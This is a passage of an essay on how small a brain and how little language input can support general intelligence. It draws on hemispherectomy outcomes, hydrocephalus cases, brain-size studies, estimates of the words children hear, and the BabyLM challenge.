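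One reason, as with birds, is that the successes come from different animals. Honey bees learned the rule about sameness, bumblebees moved the balls, wasps ranked the colours and spiders took the detours. Even within a species, researchers usually train new individuals for each study, often spending hours or days on the elements of a single task. Failures also attract less attention than successes.

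The small-circuit models add another reason. Suppose each skill needed its own circuit of 1,000 neurons, far more than the four in the counting model. A brain with a million neurons would have room for 1,000 such circuits. An animal with this kind of brain could pass many tests and still be unable to solve any problem that none of its circuits handled.

Bees are probably not built this way. They cannot have evolved a circuit for foam balls or plastic tabs, so they must adapt abilities that evolved for other purposes, such as handling flowers and remembering their locations. This is a limited form of generality. Measuring it would require giving the same bees many unrelated problems, including some they have had no preparation for.

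## People with half a brain, hydrocephalus or small brains

Experiments on crows and bees lower the upper bound for particular tasks. Cases of people who have lost much of their brain could lower it for general intelligence, because a person can talk, study, hold a job and cope with problems that nobody listed in advance. Surgeons have removed or disconnected half of the cerebral cortex in many children, and researchers have followed some of them into adulthood. A more famous case is a mathematics student who, according to his doctor, had "virtually no brain", but the evidence for that claim is much weaker.

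### Why surgeons remove a hemisphere

The cerebrum, the largest part of the brain, has a left and a right hemisphere, each mainly controlling the opposite side of the body. In a hemispherectomy, a surgeon removes one hemisphere, or its cortex, to stop severe epileptic seizures that start there and drugs cannot control. In a newer version, hemispherotomy, the surgeon leaves much of the tissue in place but cuts its connections to the rest of the brain. *Complete hemispherotomy leads to lateralized functional organization and lower level of consciousness* describes two patients whose disconnected hemisphere still had a blood supply and organised activity, but no detectable link with the other hemisphere. Both operations therefore leave the patient with one useful hemisphere.

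Most patients are children because the diseases start early. Rasmussen's encephalitis is an inflammation that gradually destroys one hemisphere. In cortical dysplasia, part of the cortex forms abnormally before birth. Other children have had a stroke or have malformed blood vessels. Waiting is risky because frequent seizures hold back development and young brains can usually reorganise more easily than adult ones. Many already have a weak arm and leg on one side, so they have less to lose from the operation.

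### Scores before and after surgery

Pulsifer, Brandt and colleagues (2004), in *The Cognitive Outcome of Hemispherectomy in 71 Children*, followed up patients who had surgery at Johns Hopkins Hospital between 1968 and 1997. The children were seven on average at surgery, and the follow-up came about five years later, when 65% no longer had seizures.

The researchers gave the patients intelligence tests, or developmental tests if they were very young or severely disabled. An IQ of 100 is average for a person's age, and about 2% of people score below 70. The whole group's average score at follow-up was 59.7. For 53 patients, the team also had scores from before the operation.

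| Cause of the seizures | Patients | Mean IQ before | Mean IQ after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rasmussen's encephalitis | 31 | 80.5 | 75.7 |
| Cortical dysplasia | 15 | 40.6 | 40.1 |
| Stroke or malformed blood vessels | 7 | 72.7 | 78.7 |

The scores of 34 patients changed by less than 15 points. Another 11 declined by more than that, and eight improved.

All these children lost roughly the same share of their cortex, so the amount of missing tissue cannot explain why the group averages after surgery differ by almost 40 points. Dysplasia may also affect the remaining hemisphere, and seizures began in the first year of life for 24 of the 27 children with dysplasia in the full group. Pulsifer and colleagues conclude that the disease affected the outcome far more than the operation did.

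The surgeons removed a diseased hemisphere, which may have contributed little or even disrupted the healthy one, so the stable scores don't show that half the cortex is surplus. In Grens's *Missing Brain Hemisphere Tied to Fortified Neural Networks*, Lynn Paul, a neuroscientist at Caltech, says the other hemisphere "is already having to handle extra responsibilities" before surgery. To measure the effect of losing a hemisphere, researchers would have to compare each child with how the same child would have done in good health.

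### Typical outcomes

Recent results are similar. *Determinants of intellectual and developmental outcomes in a multicenter pediatric hemispherotomy cohort* (Ramantani, Cserpan and colleagues, 2025) analysed the scores of 296 children and adolescents who had surgery between 2000 and 2016. Only 11% scored above 85, compared with about 84% of the general population. Another 16% scored from 70 to 84, 22% from 55 to 69, and 51% below 55. The median follow-up was only about two years, so some of these children may have improved later.

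Children whose epilepsy started later tended to do better. Those with abnormalities in the other hemisphere did worse, as did those who stayed on medication. Ramantani and colleagues recommend stopping medication without unnecessary delay, but doctors probably keep the sickest children on it, so the drugs may not be the cause of their worse outcomes.

Outcomes are worst in hemimegalencephaly, a malformation that enlarges one hemisphere. According to *Hemispherotomy in Infants with Hemimegalencephaly*, 70% to 92% of these patients have a moderate or severe intellectual disability in the long term, even though most no longer have seizures.

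Paul (2026), in *Global Neurocognitive Outcomes and Daily Living Skills after Pediatric Hemispherectomy*, studied 35 patients with better prospects, excluding people who could not speak, had a major malformation in the remaining hemisphere, or had delayed development before their seizures began. IQ scores ranged from 42 to 98. The average was 81 for patients who had lost the right hemisphere and 63 for those who had lost the left, which usually handles most of language.

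### The patients who do best

Kliemann, Adolphs and colleagues (2019), in *Intrinsic Functional Connectivity of the Brain in Adults*, deliberately chose six high-functioning adults who had lost a hemisphere in childhood. Caltech's *Patients missing one brain hemisphere show surprisingly intact neural connections* quotes team member Paul describing such people as having "optimal outcomes". The six adults' verbal comprehension scores ranged from 91 to 118 and averaged 105.5. Their scores for perceptual organisation, which involves tasks such as arranging blocks into a pattern, ranged from 72 to 95 and averaged about 85. All six scored higher on verbal comprehension than on perceptual organisation.

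The team also scanned the six adults at rest and compared them with 1,482 healthy people. Links within networks of regions that usually work together were normal, but links between networks were stronger than usual. The normal links do not explain the six adults' abilities, because *Intrinsic resting state functional connectivity in the isolated and connected hemisphere* found similar patterns in hemispheres that surgeons had disconnected from the rest of the brain. The stronger links between networks might help these people compensate. However, these links were even stronger in the disconnected hemispheres, and among the six adults they seemed strongest in those with the greatest cognitive difficulties.

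One person is enough to set an upper bound if the measurements are sound, so it does not matter that these six people were unusual. It does matter whether that person acquired the abilities before or after losing a hemisphere. The adult with the verbal score of 118 had a healthy brain until the age of ten and lost the right hemisphere at 11, so much of the learning took place with two hemispheres. Two others are better evidence about learning, because they must have learned almost everything they know with one hemisphere. One had surgery at four and scored 109 on the verbal part and 95 on the perceptual part. The other had surgery at three months and scored 91 and 72.

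Keeping old abilities with one hemisphere is easier to explain than acquiring new ones. *Case Report* (Fisher, Albrechtsen and colleagues, 2022) describes a high-functioning middle-aged man who had lost nearly all the use of one hemisphere after a stroke six years earlier. His case shows that one adult hemisphere can support many abilities, but he acquired most of them while both hemispheres still worked.

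Hemihydranencephaly is a rare condition in which one hemisphere is missing from birth. *Hemihydranencephaly* reports that most of the known patients make progress in many areas of learning and that severe intellectual disability is uncommon. Their cases are better evidence about learning than those of most surgical patients, but doctors are more likely to publish surprising cases than disappointing ones.

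The same caution applies to the famous cases. Battro's *Half a Brain is Enough* (2000) describes Nico, an Argentine boy who lost the use of his right hemisphere at three years and seven months. At school he was near the top of his class in spoken and written language, though he limped, had limited use of his left arm and could not see things on his left. Battro had followed him only to third grade, and warns readers not to assume that other children will do as well. *Modified Vertical Parasagittal Sub-Insular Hemispherotomy* reports that two patients finished university and hold driving licences, while six, or 26% of the group, had significant cognitive impairment and no prospect of social integration.

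### Reorganisation and its limits

Language is the clearest example of what one hemisphere can take over. Varadkar and Tisdall (2016), in *Language after Hemispherotomy in Rasmussen Syndrome*, summarise a French study of six children who had surgery on the left hemisphere between the ages of four and eight. Four had already lost some language before the operation. Verbal comprehension returned to normal in all six after three to eight years, but they remained weak at judging grammar, repeating words and producing sentences. "Normal" may be generous, since *The role of early immunotherapy in rasmussen’s encephalitis*, apparently referring to the same children, counts any verbal IQ above 70 as normal.

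Most people rely more on the left hemisphere to recognize words and more on the right to recognize faces. Michael Granovetter and colleagues showed pairs of words or faces to people with only one hemisphere and asked whether each pair matched. The patients were right more than 80% of the time with both, according to the National Eye Institute's *Word and face recognition can be adequately supported with half a brain* (2022). Guessing would give about 50%. Either hemisphere can therefore learn both skills fairly well, but telling two faces apart tests perception and provides little evidence about reasoning.

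This flexibility seems to have a drawback. When language moves into the right hemisphere, it may leave less room for spatial skills, which *Growing up without a right hemisphere* (2026) calls the crowding effect. That would be consistent with limited capacity. But four of Kliemann's six adults had kept the left hemisphere, where language normally develops, and they also had lower perceptual scores. The right hemisphere's usual functions may instead be harder to move, or language may take priority wherever it develops.

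It is less clear that earlier surgery leads to higher intelligence. *Adaptive Neuroplastic Responses in Early and Late Hemispherectomized Monkeys* cites evidence that people recover better from early damage. *Characterizing cognitive and neuropsychological outcomes following pediatric hemispherectomy* found that neither age at surgery nor age at first seizure predicted the diagnoses patients later received. In the studies by Ramantani and colleagues and by Paul, an earlier first seizure was associated with a worse outcome. These results are compatible if younger brains reorganise better but the diseases that start earliest do the most damage.

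Even patients who do well usually have a weak hand and lose half of their field of vision. Of 24 adult patients in a 2013 study by Ahsan Moosa and colleagues, only five had paid work. Patients may also overlook some of their difficulties. In Paul's study, patients rated their everyday skills as above average, while people who knew them rated those skills as impaired.

### Hydrocephalus and the student with "virtually no brain"

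In hydrocephalus, fluid builds up in the ventricles, the cavities inside the brain, and presses the surrounding tissue against the skull. Doctors usually treat it with a shunt, a tube that drains the fluid. *Is Your Brain Really Necessary?* (Lewin, 1980), an article in *Science*, made the condition famous by reporting the views of John Lorber, a British paediatrician who had scanned hundreds of patients.

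One of them was a university student with an IQ of 126 and a first-class degree in mathematics. Lorber said the tissue between the student's ventricles and the surface of the brain was about a millimetre thick instead of the normal 4.5 centimetres. Lorber also described a group of patients in whom fluid filled 95% of the skull. Many were severely disabled, but half had an IQ above 100.

The records are too sparse to support such remarkable claims. Discover's *"Is Your Brain Really Necessary?", Revisited* points out that Lorber never published these observations in a scientific journal. *Discrepancy between cerebral structure and cognitive functioning* (2017) cites a 1983 publication in which Lorber gave the student's IQ as 130 instead of 126. This small difference does not prove the case false, but other researchers would need the scans and test records to check it.

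*Hydrocephalus and Intelligence*, a sceptical online essay, raises further objections, several of them from the anthropologist John Hawks. One is that Lorber was looking for surprising patients and would have found those with unusual advantages. Hawks also considers it implausible that half of the most severe group had IQs above 100, since only half of healthy people do. He concedes that this is possible, but it is very odd for a group that included many severely disabled people.

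Later cases have not confirmed Lorber's. In 2007 Lionel Feuillet and colleagues described a 44-year-old French civil servant, married with two children, who went to hospital because of a weak left leg. Scans showed enormous ventricles with only a thin layer of brain tissue around them. His IQ was 75, with 84 on the verbal part and 70 on the rest, which put him 51 points below Lorber's student. Another paper, published in 2012, included scans that people often take to be the student's. According to *Hydrocephalus and Intelligence*, the 2012 paper had copied the images from elsewhere, the patient with the huge ventricles had severe impairments, and the journal retracted the paper.

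### What a thin layer on a scan shows

A scan of a person with hydrocephalus shows where there is fluid and tissue, but not how many neurons the tissue contains. Most of the cerebrum's neurons are in the cortex, which is only two to three millimetres thick, while the white matter beneath it consists mainly of fibres that connect distant regions. Fluid pressing outwards from the ventricles can stretch, thin or destroy much of the white matter while leaving most of the cortical neurons in place. It can also squeeze the neurons closer together.

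A rough calculation shows how much depends on the thickness. Suppose the inside of the skull is a sphere with a volume of 1,400 cubic centimetres, which gives it a radius of about 6.9 centimetres. A layer of tissue t centimetres thick against the skull then fills this share of the space:

1 − (1 − t/6.9)³

A layer of brain tissue one millimetre thick lining the skull fills about 4% of the space inside, or 60 cubic centimetres. At five millimetres it fills 20%, and at one centimetre 37%, or about 520 cubic centimetres. The normal neocortex is about 590 cubic centimetres, so a one-centimetre layer could hold nearly all of a person's cortex, although the scan would look almost empty.

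A layer that really was one millimetre thick everywhere would have to pack neurons about ten times as densely as normal to hold the usual 16 billion cortical neurons, which is hardly possible. If Lorber's measurement was right, the student must have lost most of his cortical neurons. But Hawks argues that scanners of the 1970s could not measure a single millimetre accurately, or show that the layer was equally thin all the way round. An error of a few millimetres would change the estimated volume of tissue several times over. The student probably had much more brain than Lorber thought, since he would be unlikely to earn a mathematics degree with a tenth of a normal cortex.

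In hydranencephaly, both hemispheres are almost entirely missing. Babies with this condition can seem normal for the first months, but they are profoundly disabled, and most die within a few years. *Hydrocephalus and Intelligence* found no reports of normal intelligence in people with the condition. This supports the view that high-functioning people with hydrocephalus still have most of their cortex.

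### Brain volume and test scores in healthy people

Brain size varies much less among healthy people, but researchers can study far more of them. In 2022 Jakob Pietschnig and colleagues combined 86 studies with more than 26,000 participants. Most of the reasonable ways to analyse the data gave a correlation between brain volume and IQ in the mid-0.20s, and the results ranged from 0.10 to 0.37.

Large collections of scans give similar figures and avoid the effect of journals' preference for positive results. In 2019 Gideon Nave and colleagues found a correlation of 0.19 between brain volume and test scores in 13,608 British adults, after allowing for height, sex, age and social background. In the same year Simon Cox and colleagues combined several tests into one measure of general ability and found a correlation of 0.28. Both teams used data from the UK Biobank, a large health study, so their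 results are not independent. Nave's team used a short, imprecise test, which lowers the correlation.

The correlation of 0.25 between brain volume and IQ is small but real. Differences in volume account for about 6% of the variation in scores (0.25² ≈ 0.06). The standard deviation is roughly 10% of the average for brain volume and 15 points for IQ, so people whose brains are 10% larger than average score about 4 points higher on average (0.25 × 15 ≈ 4). Of two people picked at random, the one with the larger brain will have the higher score about 58% of the time.

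Family background could produce such a correlation if, for example, good nutrition increased both brain size and test scores. In 2019 James Lee and colleagues compared siblings, who share much of their upbringing. Siblings with larger brains still tended to score higher, with a correlation of about 0.18 after the team corrected for measurement error. This makes it more likely that brain size itself affects scores. But men's brains are about 10% larger than women's, and the two sexes have very similar average IQs, so volume cannot be the only factor.

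If the same straight line held far outside the normal range, a person with a brain half the usual size would score about 19 points below average. Patients with Rasmussen's encephalitis score roughly that far below average, but the match may be a coincidence, since their disease also lowers their scores. Nobody knows the shape of the relationship at such small sizes, and researchers cannot use a correlation among healthy adults to identify a size at which general intelligence disappears.

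### Primary microcephaly

Some people are born with a small brain. In primary microcephaly, a mutation disrupts the division, before birth, of the cells that produce neurons. The mutation is most often in the ASPM gene. In severe cases, the adult brain is about a third of the normal size. Most people with the condition have a mild to moderate intellectual disability, and many can talk and look after themselves to some extent.

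Microcephaly usually comes with intellectual disability, but in 1987 Rossi and colleagues described families in which it did not. In 1999 John Skoyles drew on such cases to argue that large brains evolved to store expertise rather than to raise IQ. On this view, a person with a small brain could solve the short, unfamiliar problems in an intelligence test but would struggle to accumulate the knowledge of a skilled hunter or toolmaker. This resembles the argument that a neural network needs enough parameters to store its knowledge, whatever its other abilities.

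Normal intelligence scores in people with microcephaly do not reliably show that a very small brain is enough for normal intelligence. Doctors often define the condition by head circumference, which is only a rough guide to brain volume, and people with normal scores tend to have milder forms. Low scores in severely affected people do not show that a brain of that size must be less intelligent either, because a mutation that reduces the number of neurons may also disturb how they connect.

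### Small-brained fossil humans

In 2003 archaeologists on the Indonesian island of Flores found the skeleton of an adult about a metre tall with a brain of roughly 420 cubic centimetres, about the size of a chimpanzee's. They named the species *Homo floresiensis*. Stone tools from the same cave are between about 190,000 and 50,000 years old.

Critics argued that the skeleton belonged to a modern human with microcephaly or another growth disorder. Dean Falk and colleagues compared the inside of the skull with the insides of skulls from people with microcephaly and found a different shape. The wrist bones also looked unlike those of modern humans, and researchers later found bones of similarly small people from about 700,000 years ago at another site on the island. Most researchers now accept that the skeleton belongs to a separate species.

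The abilities of these people are harder to establish. Making simple stone flakes does not require human intelligence, since Kanzi, a captive bonobo, learned to make them and used them to cut a cord. Kanzi had human teachers, and his flakes were cruder. Still, the tools from Flores do not show that their makers had language or could solve a wide range of new problems.

*Homo naledi*, which lived in southern Africa roughly 300,000 years ago, had a brain of about 465 to 610 cubic centimetres. In 2023 Lee Berger and colleagues claimed that it had buried its dead and carved marks into cave walls. María Martinón-Torres and colleagues replied that the evidence supported neither claim. If the burials were real, they would suggest complex social behaviour in a brain less than half the size of a modern human's, but researchers still could not test the species' reasoning directly.

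### How far these cases lower the bound

The whole human brain has about 180 trillion synapses, of which 165 trillion are in the neocortex. Removing one hemisphere's cortex takes away about half of the latter:

180 − 165/2 ≈ 98 trillion synapses.

The upper bound falls by a factor of 1.8, but the number of neurons falls only from about 86 billion to 78 billion, because the surgeon leaves the cerebellum in place. "Half a brain" is therefore roughly right for synapses but overstates the loss of neurons. The calculation assumes that the remaining hemisphere has a normal number of synapses, which nobody has checked in these patients.

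The bound applies to what the patients can do. The adult who had surgery at four shows that about 98 trillion synapses are enough to learn language and reason with it at an average level or above. Patients with an IQ of 75 are also relevant because, although they score low compared with other people, they can hold a conversation and handle a far wider range of problems than any crow.

A factor of two is small next to the uncertainty about how many parameters a synapse is equivalent to. With Dewey's range of 0.02 to 200 parameters per synapse, the bound is between 3.6 trillion and 36 quadrillion parameters for a whole brain, and between about 2 trillion and 20 quadrillion for one hemisphere. Each range spans four powers of ten, while losing a hemisphere lowers the bound by about a quarter of a power of ten. A fossil human with a third of our brain volume would lower it by about half a power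 of ten, if its neurons and general intelligence were comparable to ours. Lorber's student, with 5% of a normal brain, would have lowered it by 1.3 powers of ten, but nobody knows how many neurons or synapses he had.

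## How much language children hear

People with one working hemisphere give an upper bound on how large a general learner must be, and children give an upper bound on how much experience it needs. Humans seem to need far less experience than machines. A common claim is that a child hears fewer than 100 million words before adolescence, while a large language model is trained on trillions. Developers know roughly how much text they used, but researchers estimated the figure for children by recording infants and toddlers and multiplying the word counts to cover the years they hadn't recorded.

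### Where the hundred million comes from

The round figure became standard through BabyLM, a competition to train language models on about as much text as a child hears. In *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*, Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2025) explain that they multiplied a range of 2 to 7 million words a year by 12 years to get 24 to 84 million, then rounded up. The yearly range comes from recordings that Jill Gilkerson and colleagues published in 2017, partly to improve on a much smaller study by Betty Hart and Todd Risley.

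In the 1980s, Hart and Risley's team visited 42 American families for an hour each month, from when the child was seven to nine months old until it turned three. *The Early Catastrophe*, an excerpt from their book that the American Federation of Teachers (AFT) published, gives the results. Children heard an average of 2,153 words an hour in 13 professional families, 1,251 in 23 working-class families and 616 in six families on welfare. Hart and Risley assumed 100 waking hours a week, or 5,200 a year. For the children on welfare, the total by age four is

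616 × 5,200 × 4 ≈ 13 million words.

The same sum gives 45 million for the children of professionals. The difference became famous as the 30-million-word gap.

Each recorded hour stood for more than 400 unrecorded hours, and the lowest average came from only six children. Most visits were also in the early evening, when families talk a lot, so the daily totals are probably too high.

Gilkerson and colleagues studied 329 families around Denver with children from two months to four years old. They put a small recorder in each child's clothing and collected 3,213 recordings of 12 hours each. Software picked out nearby adult speech and estimated the number of words. On 70 hours of recordings that people also transcribed, the software's count was 2% lower than the transcribers' count. The families averaged about 12,700 adult words a day, or 4.6 million a year, and the amount hardly changed with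 age after the first few months. The range within two standard deviations of the average is about 1.5 to 7.8 million words a year, close to BabyLM's range.

The gap between social groups was also much smaller. Children of mothers with a college degree heard about 3,000 more words a day than other children, or about 4 million more by age four. A gap of 30 million appeared only between the most talkative 2% of families and the least talkative 2%.

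Later estimates mostly reuse these recordings. *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021) uses Gilkerson and colleagues' figure of 13,000 words a day to estimate that children hear 19 million words by age four. In *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, Frank (2026) combines Hart and Risley's transcripts with those of a later study and gets an average of 1,537 words an hour, or 561,000 a month. *Cross-situational learning of large lexicons with finite memory* (2018) uses a conservative rate and a moderate one. The table extends each rate to age 13.

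| Estimate | Words per hour | Hours per day | Millions of words by age 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Cross-situational learning of large lexicons with finite memory*, cautious | 600 | 8 | 23 |
| Hart and Risley, families on welfare | 616 | 14 | 42 |
| Gilkerson and colleagues, average | 1,060 | 12 | 60 |
| Frank, average | 1,537 | 12 | 88 |
| *Cross-situational learning of large lexicons with finite memory*, middling | 1,800 | 12 | 102 |
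| Hart and Risley, professional families | 2,153 | 14 | 146 |

The number of hours a child is awake affects the totals almost as much as the hourly rate. *Cognitive Science in the era of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) assumes that infants are awake for only nine hours a day, which would cut Hart and Risley's totals by more than a third. All the recordings stop by age four, so the totals for age 13 leave out any effect of school, friends and television.

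A hundred million words by age 13 is still a reasonable round figure for a talkative home, but a billion is too high. *Once Upon a Time* (Mayer Martins, Bashir and colleagues, 2025) extrapolates from Gilkerson and colleagues to between 100 million and a billion words by that age. *Cognitive Science in the era of Artificial Intelligence* allows 0.4 seconds per spoken word. At that rate, a child who heard nonstop speech for 12 hours every day would hear only about 510 million words by 13.

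### Which words count

Hart and Risley counted mainly what parents said to the child. Sperry, Sperry and Miller (2018) objected that this leaves out much of what children hear, especially in homes with several caregivers. They studied 42 families in five communities, most of them poor or working-class. University of Colorado Boulder's *Reexamining the Verbal Environments of Children From Different Socioeconomic Backgrounds* (2018) reports that the team could not replicate the difference between income groups. In *Language Does Matter*, a reply to critics, the team adds that the gap disappeared once they also counted speech from other caregivers and overheard talk.

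Brookings' *Defending the 30 million word gap* answers that other research supports a gap and that children need speech addressed to them. Science News' *Huge ‘word gap’ holding back low-income children may not exist after all* points out that Sperry's group did not study professional families, who had the highest word counts in the original study. The new study therefore can't rule out a gap between the extremes, though it shows that income is a poor guide to how much a particular child hears.

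The low end of the range matters more than the gap for estimating the minimal scale of intelligence. All of Hart and Risley's children learned to talk, so the language they heard was enough for that, given a human brain. But if they also learned from words the researchers did not count, the 13 million counted words may not have been enough on their own. An upper bound on the language needed should therefore include everything a child could have learned from, which favours Sperry's wider definition.

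Children can learn from speech that isn't addressed to them. Marisa Casillas and colleagues reported in 2020 that people in a Tseltal Mayan village in Mexico spoke directly to small children for less than four minutes an hour, yet the children babbled and began to speak at about the usual ages. Foushee and Srinivasan found in *Infants who are rarely spoken to nevertheless understand many words* (2024) that Tseltal infants knew common nouns and greetings, and that they could only have learned the greetings by overhearing other people.

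In other settings, overheard speech seems to teach less. In 2013 Adriana Weisleder and Anne Fernald studied 29 Spanish-learning toddlers from low-income families in the United States. Children who heard more speech addressed to them had larger vocabularies, but the amount of overheard speech made no measurable difference. Perhaps Tseltal infants pay closer attention to other people's conversations because they have to. The amount of speech addressed to children differs by up to a factor of ten between cultures, but part of that difference reflects who is being addressed rather than how much language there is to learn from.

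Bergelson et al. (2019) pooled daylong recordings from North American homes and found that the share of speech addressed to the child rises with age, because the child hears less talk between adults. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) finds no agreement on how much language from books and television belongs in a realistic sample of a child's input. Children's books often contain rarer words and more complex sentences than speech does, while a child may learn less from a word on television than from one spoken by a parent who is pointing at the object. Gilkerson's software left television out of its count.

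### From childhood to age twenty

Michael Frank, a developmental psychologist at Stanford, has set rough bounds that also cover reading. Frank (2023), in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, puts the language a person hears at 100,000 to a million words a month. The upper bound adds two or three books a week. *Figure from Frank (2024) "Bridging the Data Gap"* (2024), the code Frank posted for the accompanying chart, gives the exact formulas:

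lower bound = 100,000 × 12 × age

upper bound = 1,000,000 × 12 × age + 250,000 × 52 × (age − 5)

The estimate includes reading only after age five. By age 13, the lower bound is 15.6 million words and the upper bound is 260 million (156 million heard plus 104 million read). By age 20, the bounds are 24 million and 435 million (240 million heard plus 195 million read).

The upper bound is generous. A million words a month is slightly more than Hart and Risley's estimate for professional families, and over twice the average that Gilkerson and colleagues recorded. Few six-year-olds read 250,000 words a week. Older estimates were far lower. *Effects of High-Order Co-occurrences on Word Semantic Similarities* (2008) cites an estimate of 25 million words by age 20 and calculates 40 million for someone who reads for an hour a day.

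The lower bound is more informative, for the same reason that small brains are. It amounts to about 3,300 words a day, roughly 2.2 standard deviations below Gilkerson's average. Frank argues that a child with so little input could still learn the rules of a new board game at school. That is very likely true, but the 24 million figure is an extrapolation rather than a measurement of any person. It extends a rate from early childhood over 20 years and assumes that the person never reads.

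Most leading developers no longer say how much text they use. One that does is Alibaba, which reported training its Qwen3 models, released in 2025, on about 36 trillion tokens. At three quarters of a word per token, this is 27 trillion words, although that conversion is for English and Qwen3's text covers 119 languages. Mayer Martins and colleagues give the same order of magnitude, 10¹³ words, for modern models generally. Qwen3 therefore read between

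27 trillion / 435 million ≈ 60,000

and

27 trillion / 24 million ≈ 1.1 million

times as many words as a 20-year-old has heard and read.

This ratio compares what the two learners received, not what they needed. Alibaba had no reason to stop at the smallest amount of text that would work, so 36 trillion tokens, like 100 trillion synapses, is only an upper bound on what is needed. The model also used much of the text to learn things that no single person knows. Gwern observes in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* that even a poor language model has much broader knowledge than any human. A network that had to learn only one language and what one person knows could presumably manage with less text, but that alone seems unlikely to account for a factor of 60,000.

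### Data from the other senses

Words are a small part of what a child takes in. In 2024 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that children are not short of data at all. Each of the two optic nerves has about a million fibres, and LeCun assumed that each fibre carries 10 bytes a second, which makes 20 megabytes a second for both eyes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, so the total is

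16,000 × 3,600 × 20 million ≈ 10¹⁵ bytes.

LeCun compared this with a language model trained on 10¹³ tokens of two bytes each, or 2 × 10¹³ bytes. The child has received about 50 times as much data as that model, and about 16 times as much as Qwen3, which had a larger training set. If the child's bytes count the same as bytes of text, humans are not especially sample-efficient.

Gwern replies that the raw rate is meaningless because most of the signal is predictable. Someone looking at a screen receives almost the same image from one second to the next. As a rough estimate, compressed high-definition video uses about 0.6 megabytes a second. At that rate the four-year-old has seen 3.5 × 10¹³ bytes, about half the size of Qwen3's text. Text can be compressed too, so this comparison is no more exact than LeCun's.

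LeCun replies that a system that learns by predicting its own input needs redundancy, because a perfectly compressed signal would look like noise and leave it no regularities to find. He is right, but this means that the number of bytes doesn't measure how much there is to learn from them. A thousand hours of looking at the same bedroom contain plenty of regularities, but an infant may pick up most of them in the first few hours.

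People blind from birth or infancy provide a more direct test. Nicholas Saunderson lost his sight to smallpox at about the age of one and became a professor of mathematics at Cambridge in 1711. Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman showed in 1985 that blind children learn to talk much as sighted children do, and even use words like "look" sensibly. One blind girl understood "look" as an instruction to explore something with her hands. These people lacked nearly all the data in LeCun's calculation, so neither general intelligence nor language can require it.

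Deaf people show the same for hearing. Jeffery Braden's 1994 review of intelligence testing found that deaf people score close to the hearing average on tests that don't depend on language. But most blind people can hear and most deaf people can see, so one sense may make up for the other. Helen Keller lost both sight and hearing at 19 months, learned language through signs that her teacher spelled into her hand, and graduated from college in 1904. She still had touch and movement, and may have kept some memory of those 19 months. No human case can show that a learner could manage without a body or any senses.

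Tests on artificial networks also count against the objection. If images supplied most of what text-only models lack, adding them should greatly reduce the text a model needs. According to Gwern, training on several kinds of data has not substantially changed how fast models improve with more data. This is weaker evidence than the human cases, since pictures from the internet differ greatly from what a child sees while crawling around and picking things up.

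Frank lists three possible reasons for the gap: the child's senses, what evolution has built into the child, and the social nature of the child's input. A parent adjusts to what the child is looking at and answers its questions, while a model in ordinary training gets whatever text comes next. Children may therefore learn more from each word, but nobody has quantified this advantage.

### Late access to language

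It matters to a child when language becomes available, as well as how much there is in total. More than nine in ten deaf children have hearing parents, most of whom do not sign when the child is born. Some of these children have little access to any language until they start school or later.

In 1990 Elissa Newport compared deaf adults who had all used American Sign Language for decades. Those who had learned it from birth did best on tests of its grammar, followed by those who had started at four to six, and then those who had started after 12. The late learners had by then seen far more language than any four-year-old has heard, but they still made errors that native signers do not.

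Age alone does not explain why people who learn their first language late have difficulty with it. In 2002 Rachel Mayberry and colleagues tested adults who had all begun to sign at school age. Those who had heard and spoken English before becoming deaf did well, while those with little earlier experience of any language did poorly. Early experience of one language evidently makes it easier to learn another, even when one is spoken and the other signed.

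Late access to language also affects some kinds of reasoning. Deaf children whose parents sign learn at about the same age as hearing children that other people can hold false beliefs, while deaf children of hearing parents often learn this years later. Much of deaf people's disadvantage in language comes from a lack of accessible language in early childhood rather than from not hearing, which qualifies Gwern's remark that deaf and blind people are "much worse at language tasks".

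An upper bound based on a typical child therefore holds only for input that arrives early. This limit on timing may come from how the brain matures, so it may not apply to artificial networks.

### From first words to expertise

Children need surprisingly little language to become fluent. By age four, most have heard perhaps 13 to 45 million words and speak in full sentences. As they get older, they learn more from each word they hear. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler can pick up "ibex" during a visit to the zoo.

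Frank measured this change in vocabulary reports from the parents of 1,841 children learning English, Norwegian or Japanese. In the best-fitting model, the odds that a child says a given word grow in proportion to age raised to a power κ. If every hour of listening counted equally, κ would be 1, and doubling a child's age would double the odds. The estimates of κ were between 10.6 and 13.3, so doubling the age multiplies the odds by at least 2^10.6, or about 1,500. The amount of speech the children heard hardly changed between 8 and 36 months, so extra input does not explain the acceleration. Better memory, faster processing and the use of known words to work out new ones may all contribute. Frank concedes that the reports cover only words children say, so improvements in speaking may account for part of the acceleration.

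A fluent four-year-old is still far from an adult who can practise law or repair an engine. Some of the difference comes from reading, which makes up 195 million of the 435 million words in Frank's upper bound at age 20. School also seems to improve reasoning. In 2018 Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob combined studies of more than 600,000 people and found that each additional year of education raised IQ by about one to five points. Some of these studies used changes in the school-leaving age, so it is harder to explain the result by clever people staying in school longer.

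Expertise also takes practice, and a count of the words someone has heard or read misses most of it. Chess players, for example, learn mainly from positions, their own moves and the results. In 2007 Fernand Gobet and Guillermo Campitelli reported that players needed an average of about 11,000 hours of practice to become masters, though one needed only about 3,000 and another more than 23,000. The fastest player gives the tightest upper bound on the practice required, but only for someone who already has an adult's general abilities.

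## Language models trained on as little as a child hears

Children show that about 100 million words are enough for a learner that starts with a human brain. Researchers can test whether that is also enough for an artificial network by training one on the same number of words. So far, such networks have learned much of ordinary grammar but little about the world, and they cannot reliably pick up a new task from a few examples.

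### The BabyLM competition

BabyLM, the competition that made the 100-million-word figure standard, has two main tracks, in which entrants train a language model from scratch on at most 100 million words or at most 10 million. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) describes the text the organisers provide for the larger track. About 29 million words are transcripts of conversations with children, 26 million come from children's books, 20 million from film subtitles and 15 million from a simplified Wikipedia. The rest is adult conversation. Entrants can also assemble their own text.

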